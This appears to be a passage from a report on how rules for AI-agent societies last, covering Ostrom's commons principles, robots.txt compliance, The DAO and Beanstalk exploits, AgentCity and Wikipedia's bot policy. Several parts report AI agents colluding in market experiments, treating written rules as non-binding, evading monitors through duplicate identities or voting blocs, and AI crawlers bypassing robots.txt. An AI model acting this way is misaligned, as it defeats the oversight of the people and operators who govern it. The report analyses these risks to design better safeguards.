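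Elinor Ostrom studied communities with a similar problem, such as fishers and farmers who share a fishery, a pasture or an irrigation canal and can each gain by taking a little too much. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she showed that many of them had sustained the resource for a long time without a government to enforce their rules. The lasting arrangements tended to have clear boundaries on who could use the resource, and monitors who were users themselves or answered to the users. They also tended to have graduated sanctions, which started small and rose with repeated or serious offences, and quick, cheap local forums for settling disputes.

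These features also help with coordination. Monitoring catches cheats and also reassures honest users that others are complying. A small first penalty allows for mistakes and keeps the offender in the group. An accessible forum lowers c, the burden of challenging a breach alone, because a person with a complaint no longer has to organise a boycott.

Ostrom's three levels of rules help decide which rules should be easy to change. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, applies them to a building where agents acting for tenants and owners negotiate over the heating. The permitted temperature range is an operational rule. A rule that lets a tenant's agent relax the range by up to one degree is a collective-choice rule, and a constitutional rule sets the limits of such powers. Ghoroghi would make a rule hard to amend if leaving it to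 the parties present could, at worst, harm absent or future people more than rigidity and delay would.

Törnberg draws on Ostrom and other social scientists for seven principles of AI institutions, of which four bear most directly on durability:

- Members should contribute to what they use. MoltJournal's review credits serve this purpose, and he suggests charging more of them for papers that need more reviewing. Agents could farm credits with worthless reviews, so other reviewers would check the reviews.
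- Those in authority should record their reasons and face independent appeals. He would give editorial power to agents that have performed well, though he warns that this can entrench whoever is already established.
- Evaluators should be independent. Reviewers should come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and submit their judgments before seeing anyone else's.
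- People should monitor how agents respond to the rules and revise them when agents find ways around them.

Another principle reserves the choice of goals and acceptable risks for humans, who must answer to the people affected, but it does not specify which humans. The principles can also conflict. For example, a public log that helps people hold agents to account can also help agents coordinate without permission. Törnberg offers all seven as hypotheses to test on agents, because the evidence for them is about people.

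### What carries over to software agents

Graduated sanctions and reputations work on people because an offender has to live with them. Software agents can be copied or replaced, which weakens both unless the penalty falls on the operator. Elkins and colleagues expect constitutions to gain strength with age as people come to understand them. Copying has an advantage here, because a new copy of an agent can start with the rules already in its instructions.

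Cheap new identities weaken Ostrom's boundaries and undermine graduated sanctions. Suppose the penalties for a first, second and third offence are 1, 10 and 100, and a new identity costs 2. An operator that changes identity after every offence pays 1 for the first and 3 for each one after that, and never reaches the heavier penalties. False identities also distort expectations, because a hundred agents that seem ready to defend a rule may all belong to one operator. Requiring a large deposit or proof of who the operator is would help, but would also keep out some honest newcomers.

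In a fork, some participants leave with a copy of the system and run it under different rules. Hardin (2014), in *Social Yes; Contract No*, argues that people usually do better to accept a constitution than to try to change it, because it is hard to move everyone to new rules together. Forking weakens this reason for rules to last, but only partly, because the group that leaves can copy the software but not the customers and trading partners who stay behind. Participants who can leave easily also have less reason to stay and defend the rules. If seller A could move to another marketplace and be sure of getting 0.5, the value of a challenge, 3p − 1, would have to exceed 0.5, which raises the threshold for p from 1/3 to 1/2. But a company that fears losing its sellers may behave better without being challenged.

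Agents' capabilities change within months, which strengthens the case for flexible rules. Elkins and colleagues reason that a rigid constitution that suits a slowly changing society may fail in a fast-changing one. But Hadfield and Weingast's buyers will accept the losses from a boycott only if they expect the rule to last. A sensible compromise is to let technical rules change quickly but keep the procedure for changing them stable.

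Many agents with different owners run on the same model and share its errors, so monitoring by many members, which works in human groups, is less reliable among them. If three independent monitors each miss 20% of breaches, all three miss the same breach only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). Three copies with the same blind spot still miss 20%. Copies can coordinate more easily, however, because they are likely to classify an act the same way and can expect each other to. They may also coordinate against the rules. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites market experiments in which agents divided up products or reduced competition without being told to.

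Code can remove the need for coordination when a rule forbids a specific action. If a payment system refuses every purchase above a spending limit, the limit holds without anyone having to expect others to object to overspending. Ghoroghi distinguishes this from enforcement, which detects and punishes a breach afterwards. Rules about outcomes are harder to build in. A checker can block a heating command that would make a flat too cold according to its model of the building, but the flat may still get too cold because of something the model omits. The checker can also be wrong, so it needs auditors and a route of appeal. This brings back the circle that Klochko and Ordeshook describe, because the parties must still be able to act together against whoever controls the checker.

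There is also less reason to keep rules short when software executes them. An ordinary program would need roughly the absurdly detailed version of the bus-seat rule, and software can read a long rulebook in moments. Agents built on language models can apply vaguer rules, but two such agents may then classify the same act differently, which is the problem Hadfield and Weingast's buyers started with.

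Pierucci and colleagues raise the more general concern that a capable agent may treat written principles as non-binding when they interfere with its goals. They want to rely on monitoring, rewards and sanctions instead. The coordination theory never depended on agents respecting the text, so this concern damages it less than it may seem. An agent indifferent to a rule might still help defend it if the agent expected others to join and stood to gain. Experiments are needed to establish whether agents form such expectations and act on them as people do.

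### Five questions for any rule system

1. Who had a say in the rules? The answer matters most for those whose help enforcement requires. Sunni leaders stayed out of the drafting of Iraq's 2005 constitution, which Elkins and colleagues think severely damaged its legitimacy. Brazil's drafters in 1987–88 took proposals from ordinary citizens, and the result has outlasted the typical Latin American constitution. In an agent ecosystem it makes sense to count operators, since one operator can send in any number of agents.

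2. How do the rules change? The Articles of Confederation required every state to approve an amendment. Congress's first proposal, a 5% duty on imports, failed because of Rhode Island, as Mittal and colleagues recount, and within a few years reformers had given up on amendment and replaced the Articles. The opposite danger is a procedure so easy that one party can rewrite the rules at will.

3. How detailed are they? Detail is useful where members would otherwise disagree about what counts as a breach. It can also date quickly. Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph, and a rulebook tied to one version of a protocol could be out of date within a year.

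4. Who detects breaches, and who punishes them? These may be different parties, and each needs both the means and a reason to act. A monitor that can't punish depends on others to respond, and a penalty works only if it reaches someone who will still be there to bear it.

5. What shock has the system met? A quiet record may mean that potential offenders expect a response, or that nobody has yet had much to gain from an offence. National constitutions have faced coups and lost wars. Comparable tests for an agent ecosystem would be a large theft, a flood of new agents, a change of owner, or a new model that can get around the existing controls.

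## Robots.txt: a voluntary rule for web crawlers since 1994

Web crawlers are programs that follow links and copy the pages they find. Search engines, archives, price-comparison sites and AI companies use them, and anyone can release a new one. Since 1994, crawlers have shared one voluntary rule, which is to read a site's robots.txt file before fetching anything else and to stay out of the parts of the site that the file lists.

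### What the file can and can't do

A site owner puts the file at the top level of the site, where every crawler knows to look. It can be as short as this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/index.html
```

The asterisk stands for all crawlers that have no entry of their own. The second line disallows the archive for them, and the third allows one page in it. If two lines apply to the same page, the crawler should follow the one with the longer path.

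A crawler can ignore robots.txt and still download the pages it disallows, because the server sends pages to whoever requests them. *RFC 9309*, the current standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes the instructions as rules that crawlers are "requested to honor" and "not a form of access authorization". A crawler also chooses the name it gives, so one that is blocked under its own name can try again as Googlebot.

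### From a mailing list to a standard

Martijn Koster, a webmaster, devised robots.txt after crawlers overwhelmed his site, according to *The case for the robots exclusion protocol*, a workshop paper. He revised an early version after discussion on a robots mailing list, and by 30 June 1994 most of the robot authors on the list had agreed to it. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) contains the agreed text, with a warning that it is "not enforced by anybody". Three days later, Koster (1994) reported in *ANNOUNCE* that most robots in operation already used the file or would soon.

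Robot authors gave up little by agreeing to obey robots.txt, because it mostly excluded pages that weren't worth having. Koster recommended the file for large archives and for scripts that generate huge numbers of web addresses, where a crawler could waste a lot of time.

The rule then went 28 years without formal standing, although search engines followed it for more than two decades of that time. Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2019) submitted a draft standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, to the IETF. Koster's three co-authors worked at Google, whose search engine depended on the rule. The IETF published the final version as RFC 9309 in September 2022.

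### The bargain with search engines

Site owners let crawlers in because search engines sent them visitors. *aipref update*, a technical post on the IETF's current work, explains that sites earned money from these visitors, often through advertising, while search engines sold advertising of their own. An early audit of robots.txt files found that sites favoured some crawlers over others roughly in line with the crawlers' market share, according to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025).

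The exchange can lose money for the site. Suppose, as an invented example, that serving 1,000 pages to a crawler costs a site 10 cents and each visitor is worth 2 cents. If a search engine sends back 20 visitors for those pages, the site gains 30 cents. If an AI answer engine sends back one visitor, the site loses 8 cents and would do better to block that engine's crawler.

AI companies have reduced the benefit to websites of being crawled and increased the burden. People who get their answer from a chatbot have less reason to visit the page it came from, and AI companies request many more pages, both to train models and to look things up while answering. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) cites figures from the analytics company Known Agents showing that bots accounted for about 34% of pageviews on more than 5,000 randomly selected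 websites over a recent 90-day period. About 29% of those bots were AI-related.

The crawler's incentives have changed too. Suppose it gains g by taking forbidden pages, and with probability d the site catches it and cuts off access worth L. The crawler does better by obeying as long as g is less than d × L. In 1994, g was close to zero. When a newspaper closes its articles to AI companies, g is large because those companies want the articles. L may also be smaller for a company that needs only one copy for training than for one that answers questions about the news and has to keep coming back.

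*aipref update* takes a more hopeful view, arguing that an AI company's reputation is worth protecting. If one company's misconduct drove sites to block crawlers outright, its competitors might be blocked next, so they have a reason to object to the misconduct. This resembles the sellers' coordination game, with crawler operators policing each other.

### How well crawlers comply

The best evidence comes from *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, an experiment by Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025). They studied 36 websites at Duke University for about 40 days, collecting 3.9 million requests and following 130 bots that identified themselves. On one busy site, they posted three successively stricter versions of robots.txt for two weeks each.

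Bots complied less as the robots.txt rules became stricter. Bots that analyse websites for search marketing complied best, search engine crawlers were among the worst, and AI assistants and AI data scrapers were in between. Crawlers for AI search rarely checked the file.

The busiest search engine crawler was YisouSpider, which belongs to a Chinese search engine and made up 16% of all traffic, against 1.2% for Googlebot. A Chinese search engine probably sends few visitors to an American university, so it has little to offer in return for crawling the site. The poor average for search engines, which seems to contradict the idea of a bargain, may therefore be very weak evidence about Google.

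Kim and colleagues also found that some apparent breaches came from impostors using the names of well-behaved bots. Only 42% of visits came from bots with recognised names. The rest came from people and anonymous bots, whose compliance is much harder to judge. An earlier test they describe was more encouraging but covered only seven AI crawlers. The six that had promised to obey the file did so, while ByteDance's Bytespider, which had made no promise, ignored it.

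A crawler doesn't need to reread robots.txt before every page, so a low share of requests for the file doesn't show that crawlers ignore it. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports data from the company ScalePost on crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The crawlers made about a billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days, and 0.15% of the requests were for robots.txt. That is about 1.5 million requests, or an average of up to 1,000 a day for each property, which is more than enough to keep up with changes to the file. The average could still hide crawlers that never request it.

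The rule doesn't clearly cover all AI agents. Koster's later and stricter specification, also called *A Standard for Robot Exclusion*, defines a robot as a program that retrieves a page and then, recursively, everything the page links to. An agent that opens one page to answer a user's question doesn't clearly fit this definition. *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's page-fetching bot reaches sites that have disallowed it, and OpenAI warns site owners in its documentation that the file may not stop the bot. *Explaining robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) puts the share of AI fetchers in Europe that ignored the file at 15%. Such visits will presumably become more common as personal agents spread.

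Other operators evade the rule on purpose. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, has used undeclared "stealth crawlers" to get around robots.txt, according to a Cloudflare investigation that Deck cites.

### More sites say no

Site owners began adding restrictions to their robots.txt files after generative AI took off around 2022, and by 2026 blocking AI crawlers was common. The IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, reports in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that 41.3% of the sites it crawled disallowed the bot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers use for training, and 38.5% disallowed Bytespider. Zyte, which sells scraping tools, reports in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* that nearly four in ten of the world's top sites are closed to AI crawlers that obey the file.

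Some publishers have gone further and closed their sites to every bot except those on a list. Dow Jones did this in May 2026 for The Wall Street Journal and its other consumer news sites. The Journal's list has more than 60 entries, including search engines and three OpenAI scrapers. OpenAI has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp. Reuters and Time now keep their own lists, according to *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026).

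Disallowing all bots by default is still rare. Known Agents found that about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers do it. Most of the others list the bots they want to block, but their lists omit most of the more than 2,000 AI-related bots that Known Agents tracks.

### Asking for limits on use

Robots.txt covers crawling but not what happens to the content afterwards. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google repeated this point in October. The IETF's AI Preferences working group has been trying to fill the gap for nearly two years. Its September draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), lets a site allow or disallow three uses: training a generative model, giving the page to such a model as input, and search. If two statements conflict, the more restrictive one applies. A companion draft from the group would put these preferences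 in a new line of robots.txt.

Progress has been slow. The group planned to send its standards for publication in August 2026, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts*, but the September text still had a notice saying it didn't reflect the group's consensus. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-aipref-01* (2026) show that members argued in April about whether training a spam filter should count as AI training and whether a search engine may translate the snippets it displays. One member objected that controlling how people use published information conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web.

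Rather than wait, four large companies put forward a shorter proposal on 30 October. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted it, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed it the same day. Under it, a site writes an ordinary robots.txt entry but puts `__usage_ai-training` in place of a crawler's name. If the next line is `Disallow: /`, the site has refused AI training by every participating company.

Microsoft will honour the AI training opt-out signal from 1 February 2027, and Google aims to do so early that year, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Anthropic has started work but given no date. OpenAI promises support "in the coming months" in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* and describes the effort as voluntary. Meta has made no commitment.

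Kelley's proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, has no formal standing at the IETF, according to its page. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, thinks this may not matter, because adoption by four such large companies could make the proposal the standard in practice. She regrets that it has no equivalent for search. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive calls it "window dressing" because the companies haven't promised to stop buying material from other scrapers or using Common Crawl.

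A deeper weakness is that site owners can't easily check whether anyone obeys. They can see in their server logs when a crawler fetches a forbidden page, but they can't tell from the logs whether a company trained a model on a page it was allowed to fetch, so d in the earlier formula drops towards zero. The European Union applies some outside pressure through its code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to following machine-readable preferences. The code is also voluntary, though most of the largest American and European model developers have signed it.

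### Signatures, payments, blocks and lawsuits

Site owners also want to know who is really visiting. They can compare a crawler's IP address with the ranges that well-behaved operators publish, but scrapers can easily switch addresses. Web Bot Auth, the scheme that OpenAI wants shops to recognise, uses signatures that are harder to fake. Only the bot's operator holds the secret key needed to make one, so an impostor who copies only the bot's name will fail the check.

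Many bots do not use signatures. In *The AI User-Agent Landscape in 2026*, Manic counts at least five kinds of AI visitor, which identify themselves in very different ways. Signatures also do not help sites detect an unsigned bot that imitates a human reader. Bot operators have more reason to sign when sites treat unsigned bots worse, so signing should work best on sites that keep lists of approved visitors.

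Those lists also help publishers sell access. Dow Jones told Deck that its new policy is meant to make companies negotiate, and The Atlantic allows only bots that are covered by a licensing deal or bring significant traffic. So far, most of the money has gone to publishers large enough to get a meeting with an AI company, and local newspapers have less to bargain with.

Websites can also block crawlers outright. After People Inc., a magazine publisher, began refusing connections from unapproved bots at the start of 2026, the number of different bots it blocked rose from 2,000 to more than 30,000. Network companies such as Cloudflare sell blocking tools that don't depend on voluntary compliance, but these tools can't catch every bot, and AI can now easily solve the puzzles that once kept bots out. A site that blocks too much may also disappear from the AI answers its readers see. Microsoft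 warns publishers that refusing to let its AI products retrieve their pages could make them less visible in those products.

Publishers also go to court. News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, said in November that the company would try to persuade AI firms to pay "or we'll sue you". The legal force of robots.txt is unsettled. *Is Misinformation More Open?* cites legal research arguing that violations may have legal consequences, but *aipref update* says there is no widely agreed legal protection for sites' preferences.

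### Why the file has lasted

Most of the people who had to follow the 1994 rule had agreed to it, which helped at the start. This fits the theory that rules need to suit those whose cooperation they depend on. The current talks are less inclusive. Cooper notes that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have been active in the IETF group while OpenAI has contributed little, and operators who disguise their crawlers have no reason to take part.

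Site owners can also rewrite the file's instructions in a minute. Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's software skips any line it doesn't recognise, so adding a new kind of line doesn't affect the old ones. But the new line has no effect until crawlers are programmed to read it. Kelley avoided this problem by reusing the User-agent line, though under his scheme a site that already blocks every crawler with an asterisk must still add the new entry to refuse AI training.

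Changing the shared format is much harder, because it takes broad agreement. The four companies bypassed that process with their announcement, which Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, called "the antithesis" of how standards should develop. Some national leaders who couldn't get an amendment through the legislature have replaced the whole constitution. The companies had an easier option, because they could add to the old file without replacing it.

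A sceptic could argue that robots.txt survives as a file but no longer works as a rule. Keeping the file takes almost no effort, so its presence on a site is no evidence that crawlers obey it. The Duke experiment supports this last point, but it can't show that compliance has fallen, because nobody ran a comparable experiment when search engines dominated crawling. Overall compliance could also drop without any crawler changing its behaviour, because sites now forbid more than they used to, and Kim and colleagues found that crawlers are less likely to obey stricter files.

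The loss of a shared benefit has weakened robots.txt more than its age has. Publishers that block almost every other crawler still allow search engines, which send them visitors. An AI company that badly wants the pages a site withholds, but sends it few visitors, has little incentive to honor the site's request. Dow Jones's robots.txt file can still lead to negotiations with a company that would rather pay than be blocked or sued. It has much less effect on a scraper that the publisher can't identify or sue.

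## The DAO and Beanstalk: rules executed by code

A crawler can ignore robots.txt because nothing in the file stops it. On a blockchain, software can carry out the rules, so nobody can choose whether to obey them. But failures at The DAO in 2016 and at Beanstalk in 2022 suggest that reliable enforcement is not enough to make rules durable.

### How code holds money and counts votes

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. The computers accept a new entry only if it follows the rules in the software they run. On Ethereum, the record can also contain programs called smart contracts. A smart contract can own ether, Ethereum's currency, and pays it out when someone meets the conditions in its code. For example, a contract for a bet could hold both stakes and pay the winner without a bookmaker, and the loser couldn't stop the payment by objecting.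 Nobody can correct a mistake in a contract's code unless the programmers built in a way to change it.

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, uses smart contracts to manage a common fund. Members hold tokens, which they can buy and sell, and each token usually carries one vote. A proposal includes the code that will run if it passes, such as code that pays a developer 500 ether. The contract counts the votes, checks that enough were cast (the quorum), and runs the code. Many DAOs let holders delegate their votes to someone more active, and many impose a timelock, a waiting period between a successful vote and the running of the code.

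### The DAO and the Ethereum fork

The DAO, one of the first of these organisations, was an investment fund whose members would vote on which projects to finance. It raised more than $150 million in May 2016, according to *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million* (Morris, 2016). Its published terms gave the code priority over any description of the fund in words.

Members who disagreed with the majority could split off into a "child" DAO and take their share of the money. On 17 June an attacker exploited this exit. The contract sent a departing member's ether before updating its record of what it owed that member. A program that received the ether could therefore request another withdrawal immediately, and the contract would pay again based on the old record. If a member entitled to 100 ether made 30 requests before the record changed, the contract would pay out 3,000.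 Programmers call this flaw reentrancy. The attacker took more than 3.6 million ether, worth about $60 million, roughly a third of the fund.

The next morning, someone claiming to be the attacker published an open letter. The writer claimed to have "carefully examined the code" and presented the withdrawals as a legitimate use of it. This argument was hard to rebut under The DAO's own terms, because the code had allowed every payment.

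The members couldn't stop the attack by amending the rules, because an ordinary proposal needed at least two weeks of debate. The contract also had no emergency stop. Fortune (2016) reported that a group of friendly hackers calling themselves Robin Hood used the same kind of attack to move other money to safety, with partial success. The splitting rules happened to hold the stolen ether in a child DAO for about four weeks.

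That left time to change Ethereum itself. Its developers prepared software that would move about 12 million ether, both stolen and rescued, into a new contract from which members could reclaim 1 ether for every 100 tokens. *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016), written for the Ethereum Foundation, said that "no decision is the right one" and that no single entity could make it. A poll of ether holders would set the default in Geth, the foundation's software, and users could override it. The change took effect on 20 July. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that roughly 85% of miners, whose computers added new entries to the ledger, adopted it. A minority kept the old ledger, on which the attacker still had the stolen ether. That ledger continues as Ethereum Classic.

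Supporters of the fork could point out that it returned the depositors' money and left everyone else's balances alone. Opponents complained of conflicts of interest, and several Ethereum developers, including Buterin, had served as The DAO's curators. Opponents also thought the fork broke Ethereum's founding principles. *Ethereum Block 1,920,000*, a page about the first block of the new ledger, records that some miners refused the fork because the protocol itself had no defect. If a majority could reverse one contract, nobody could be sure that any other was final.

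The opponents were right about finality, but their argument also applies to their own ledger, Ethereum Classic, which kept the original entries because enough people chose to keep running it. Each miner had to guess which ledger others would accept, since coins on an abandoned one would be worth little. A public poll and a fixed date helped miners make the same guess, much as a published clause helped the two sellers decide to challenge a breach. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* credits the episode with establishing Ethereum's "social layer", Buterin's term for the people who define and uphold the network's priorities. The DAO's own rules had lasted less than three months before people acting outside its procedures replaced them.

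### Beanstalk's emergency route

Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to hold its value at one dollar. Its rules were easier to change quickly. According to the security firm Halborn, a two-thirds vote could put a proposal into effect after 24 hours, bypassing the standard process.

The attacker obtained the votes with a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the whole transaction is reversed, so the lender needs no collateral. To reach two-thirds of the vote against existing votes of V, a newcomer needs 2V, because 2V/(2V + V) = 2/3. With a loan of $1 billion, an attacker could therefore reach two-thirds against existing holdings of up to about $500 million.

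On 17 April 2022 the attacker borrowed about that much and used it to approve a proposal submitted the day before. The proposal, supposedly a donation to Ukraine, sent Beanstalk's funds to the attacker. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, puts the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the development team, Beanstalk Farms, counts about $77 million in users' assets. It excludes Beanstalk's own tokens, which probably explains most of the difference from the $182 million.

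Beanstalk did have a delay, but it was in the wrong place. The 24 hours ran before the decisive vote, so they gave members time to read the proposal but not to respond to the new majority. Several changes would have helped:

- Counting only the tokens that people held before voting opened would have given the borrowed tokens no votes. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) describes a similar defence, in which newly acquired tokens carry no vote for a while.
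- A timelock after the vote would have stopped the attacker from repaying the loan with the stolen money in the same transaction. It would also have given members time to withdraw or organise a veto.
- A cap on how much one proposal can spend would have reduced the loss whoever won the vote.

Delays also slow the response to a real emergency, and they do little when nobody is paying attention. *SoK* describes a 2023 attack on Synthetify, a DAO that had been inactive for months. Voting stayed open for seven days. The attacker bought enough tokens to make proposals, submitted more than 20 meaningless ones to see whether anyone would notice, then passed one that took the funds, with no votes against it.

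### Too slow to repair, too quick to capture

| | The DAO | Beanstalk |
|---|---|---|
| What the code allowed | Repeated withdrawals of the same money | A majority made of borrowed tokens |
| Time needed to pass a proposal | At least two weeks | One day by the emergency route |
| Who intervened | Ethereum's developers, miners and users | The development team |
| What followed | A fork that replaced the rules and refunded members | A pause, then plans for a safer relaunch |

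Both attacks complied fully with the code, so better enforcement would only have carried them out more reliably. The DAO's members had no way to correct a rule that no longer did what they wanted. Beanstalk had a quick way to act, but a stranger who held voting power for a few seconds used it against the members. National constitutions that are easier to amend tend to last longer, but a legislature can't be borrowed for one transaction the way Beanstalk's voting power was.

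The two failures call for different remedies. A DAO needs to be able to stop payments quickly, but it can take its time over spending the treasury or rewriting the rules. A mistaken pause delays users by hours or days, whereas a mistaken payment may be impossible to recover. Beanstalk Farms did shut off governance and pause the system, but only after the theft. Whoever holds the power to pause could also use it to block proposals they dislike, so it should expire unless the members renew it.

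It is less clear how hard it should be to change the amendment procedure. Cardano, another blockchain, lets its members vote to change the conditions for future votes. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) lists as an open question whether such rules should be harder to change than ordinary ones, and whether that would bring "useful stability or harmful rigidity". The Beanstalk case supports making them harder to change, because otherwise a majority that lasts one day could remove the delays meant to restrain it.

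In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider argues that working governance always combines fixed mechanisms with people's judgement. He once favoured building online communities on strictly predictable software, but now doubts this approach, partly because DAOs built that way were gamed and hacked so much. The DAO was meant to run without human judgement, but in the end it had to rely on the judgement of the rest of the Ethereum community. Only a system important enough for outsiders to rescue has that option.

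### Who votes

Safeguards such as a veto depend on members who pay attention, and few token holders do. In March 2024, *SoK* found that on average only 5% of all tokens were used in the most recent votes of 26 DAOs. At that turnout, anyone who acquires slightly more than 5% of the tokens can outvote all the usual voters combined.

More recent figures are no better. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) examined Uniswap, a large cryptocurrency exchange run by a DAO. On average, the biggest voter in each voting event cast about 7 million votes, or 46% of all votes cast, which implies a total of about 15 million. Uniswap has a billion tokens, so turnout was around 1.5%, although some of the events were preliminary polls. Concentration declined gradually over the period.

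DAOs introduced delegation partly to raise turnout, but *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) finds that it often makes the distribution of power more unequal. Tally, a popular voting website, lets token holders sort delegates by voting power but offers little help in finding one who shares their views. Already powerful delegates therefore tend to attract more votes.

*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examines 54 DAOs. In the median DAO, the largest delegate controlled about 42% of the delegated votes, and the ten largest controlled about 98%. In about two-thirds of the 38 DAOs where the delegated votes could reach a quorum, the largest delegate could reach it alone. Madhwal and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove anyone has captured these organisations. A delegate who meets the quorum can still lose the vote, and a large, attentive one may be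 the best defence against a hostile proposal. Still, a few people have often been left to decide, even though the rules let everyone vote.

Insiders are often among them. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 872 DAOs. In about 66 of them (7.54%), project owners, developers and other contributors had enough votes, on average, to decide outcomes by themselves.

### AgentCity: smart contracts as law for agents

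*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a blockchain economy for agents that belong to many different owners. It divides power among three branches. Agents make the laws, which are smart contracts that divide a project into tasks and set budgets, deadlines and quality standards. Software carries out the contracts, and humans judge disputes. Every agent has a registered owner who bears the penalties.

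The contracts form three tiers. Humans write the foundational ones, which set the economy's purpose and hard limits, and the procedural ones, which govern how each branch works. Agents can't amend either. They legislate only on the third tier, which covers tasks, by ranking competing proposals. Each agent has one vote, and the quorum is 60%. An automated check then rejects any contract that exceeds its budget, requires abilities the agents don't have, violates the separation of powers, or contains inconsistent dependencies between tasks.

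Agents also put down deposits. As with crawlers, cheating is unprofitable if the expected penalty is greater than the gain. If a cheat could gain V, and the system catches cheating with probability P and takes a fraction r of the deposit, the deposit must exceed V/(P × r). With Ruan and Zhang's figures of P = 0.805 and r = 0.33, a critical task in a $100,000 project requires a deposit of about $376,000. Honest agents get the deposit back, but tying up that much money costs about $103 a day at 10% interest. Ruan and Zhang concede that this could concentrate the work among well-funded operators.

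The design fixes part of what went wrong at The DAO. A panel of human adjudicators can freeze a suspicious operation and amend the foundational rules, so nobody would need to fork the blockchain. But the automated checks would not catch the type of flaw The DAO had. Ruan and Zhang estimate that a human reviewer would spot it 40–60% of the time, and they require human review only for high-risk projects. An early draft of their own contract for returning deposits had the same flaw until a reviewer noticed it.

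The protection against a Beanstalk-style capture is better, though incomplete. Tokens carry no votes, and a hostile majority of agents could misdirect tasks but couldn't rewrite the higher rules. However, the system counts agents, not owners, and an agent's registration deposit is refundable. If the deposit were the suggested $10,000, an operator facing 200 agents could register 201 of its own for about $2 million and recover the money afterwards. Software looks for agents that vote alike, but Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that a group coordinating only on important votes might escape detection indefinitely.

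The human branch also has an emergency route. If fewer than half the usual number of panel members are available and free of conflicts of interest, one senior adjudicator can act alone, subject to a later audit. This can help stop a theft, but the audit can't undo a bad payment that has already gone through.

AgentCity has not yet shown that any of this works. Ruan and Zhang report only small pilots with five agents and simulated contracts, and say the main experiments are still in progress. They plan 40 runs with 200 agents each, comparing the full system with weaker versions and with no rules. Halfway through, they will remove 20 reputable agents, declare one finished project defective, and add 15 hostile agents, five of which vote as a bloc. With five votes out of 195, the bloc may be enough to test whether the software can detect collusion, but it is far too small to test what happens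 when colluders win.

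## Wikipedia's bot policy and Moltbook: platforms with automated members

English Wikipedia has governed automated editors for about two decades with two safeguards that AgentCity also uses: accountable owners and humans who can stop a program. Volunteers write programs called bots to undo vandalism, repair links and do other repetitive work. A committee of volunteers decides which bots may edit. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 with hardly any such controls.

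### How a bot gets permission to edit

Suppose an editor named Ana wants a program to update several thousand links to a government website that has changed its address. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, she first creates a separate account for the program, usually with "Bot" at the end of its name, and links it to her own. She doesn't have to give her legal name, but her account connects the bot to her past edits and her reputation among other editors. She must repair any damage the bot does.

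Ana then files a public request that states what the bot will do, how fast, and whether it will run without supervision. She has to show that other editors want the task done and that she has experience with this kind of work. Updating links is a good candidate because a program can do it mechanically. A request to correct spelling without supervision would probably fail, because the policy generally rules out unsupervised changes that depend on context, and such a bot could "correct" a deliberate misspelling in a quotation.

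Any editor can comment on the request. A member of the Bot Approvals Group usually allows a short trial, during which Ana reviews the bot's edits and fixes its mistakes. If the trial goes well and other editors support the task, the group approves it. The account then gets a "bot" flag, which lifts some technical limits and hides its edits from the default list of recent changes, so honest operators have a reason to apply. The bot should still make no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval. Ana would normally have to file another request before giving the bot a completely new task. *Factors Influencing Approval* (2020), which examined the project pages of 100 bots, found that approval was related to a bot's usefulness and to whether it ran automatically or manually.

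If the bot misbehaves, complaints go to Ana first. Many bots also have a stop button on their user page. Any administrator (an editor with extra powers) can block a bot that malfunctions, runs without approval or strays from its task, and the group can withdraw its approval. These steps resemble the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in lasting communities. Ana can appeal the group's decisions on a public noticeboard. The group has no authority over her own conduct, which Wikipedia's ordinary dispute procedures cover. Permission also lapses if neither the bot nor its operator has been active for two years.

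### How editors change the policy

Editors amend the policy by debating proposed text on its talk page. In one debate, archived in *Bot policy/Archive 22*, an editor listed a draft's significant changes, including a trial of about a month for contested tasks and a new section on appeals. By 2024 the policy had an appeals section, but extended trials had no fixed length. Wider discussions can also change the rules. After one in 2022, most mass-created articles had to cite at least one independent source with substantial coverage of the subject.

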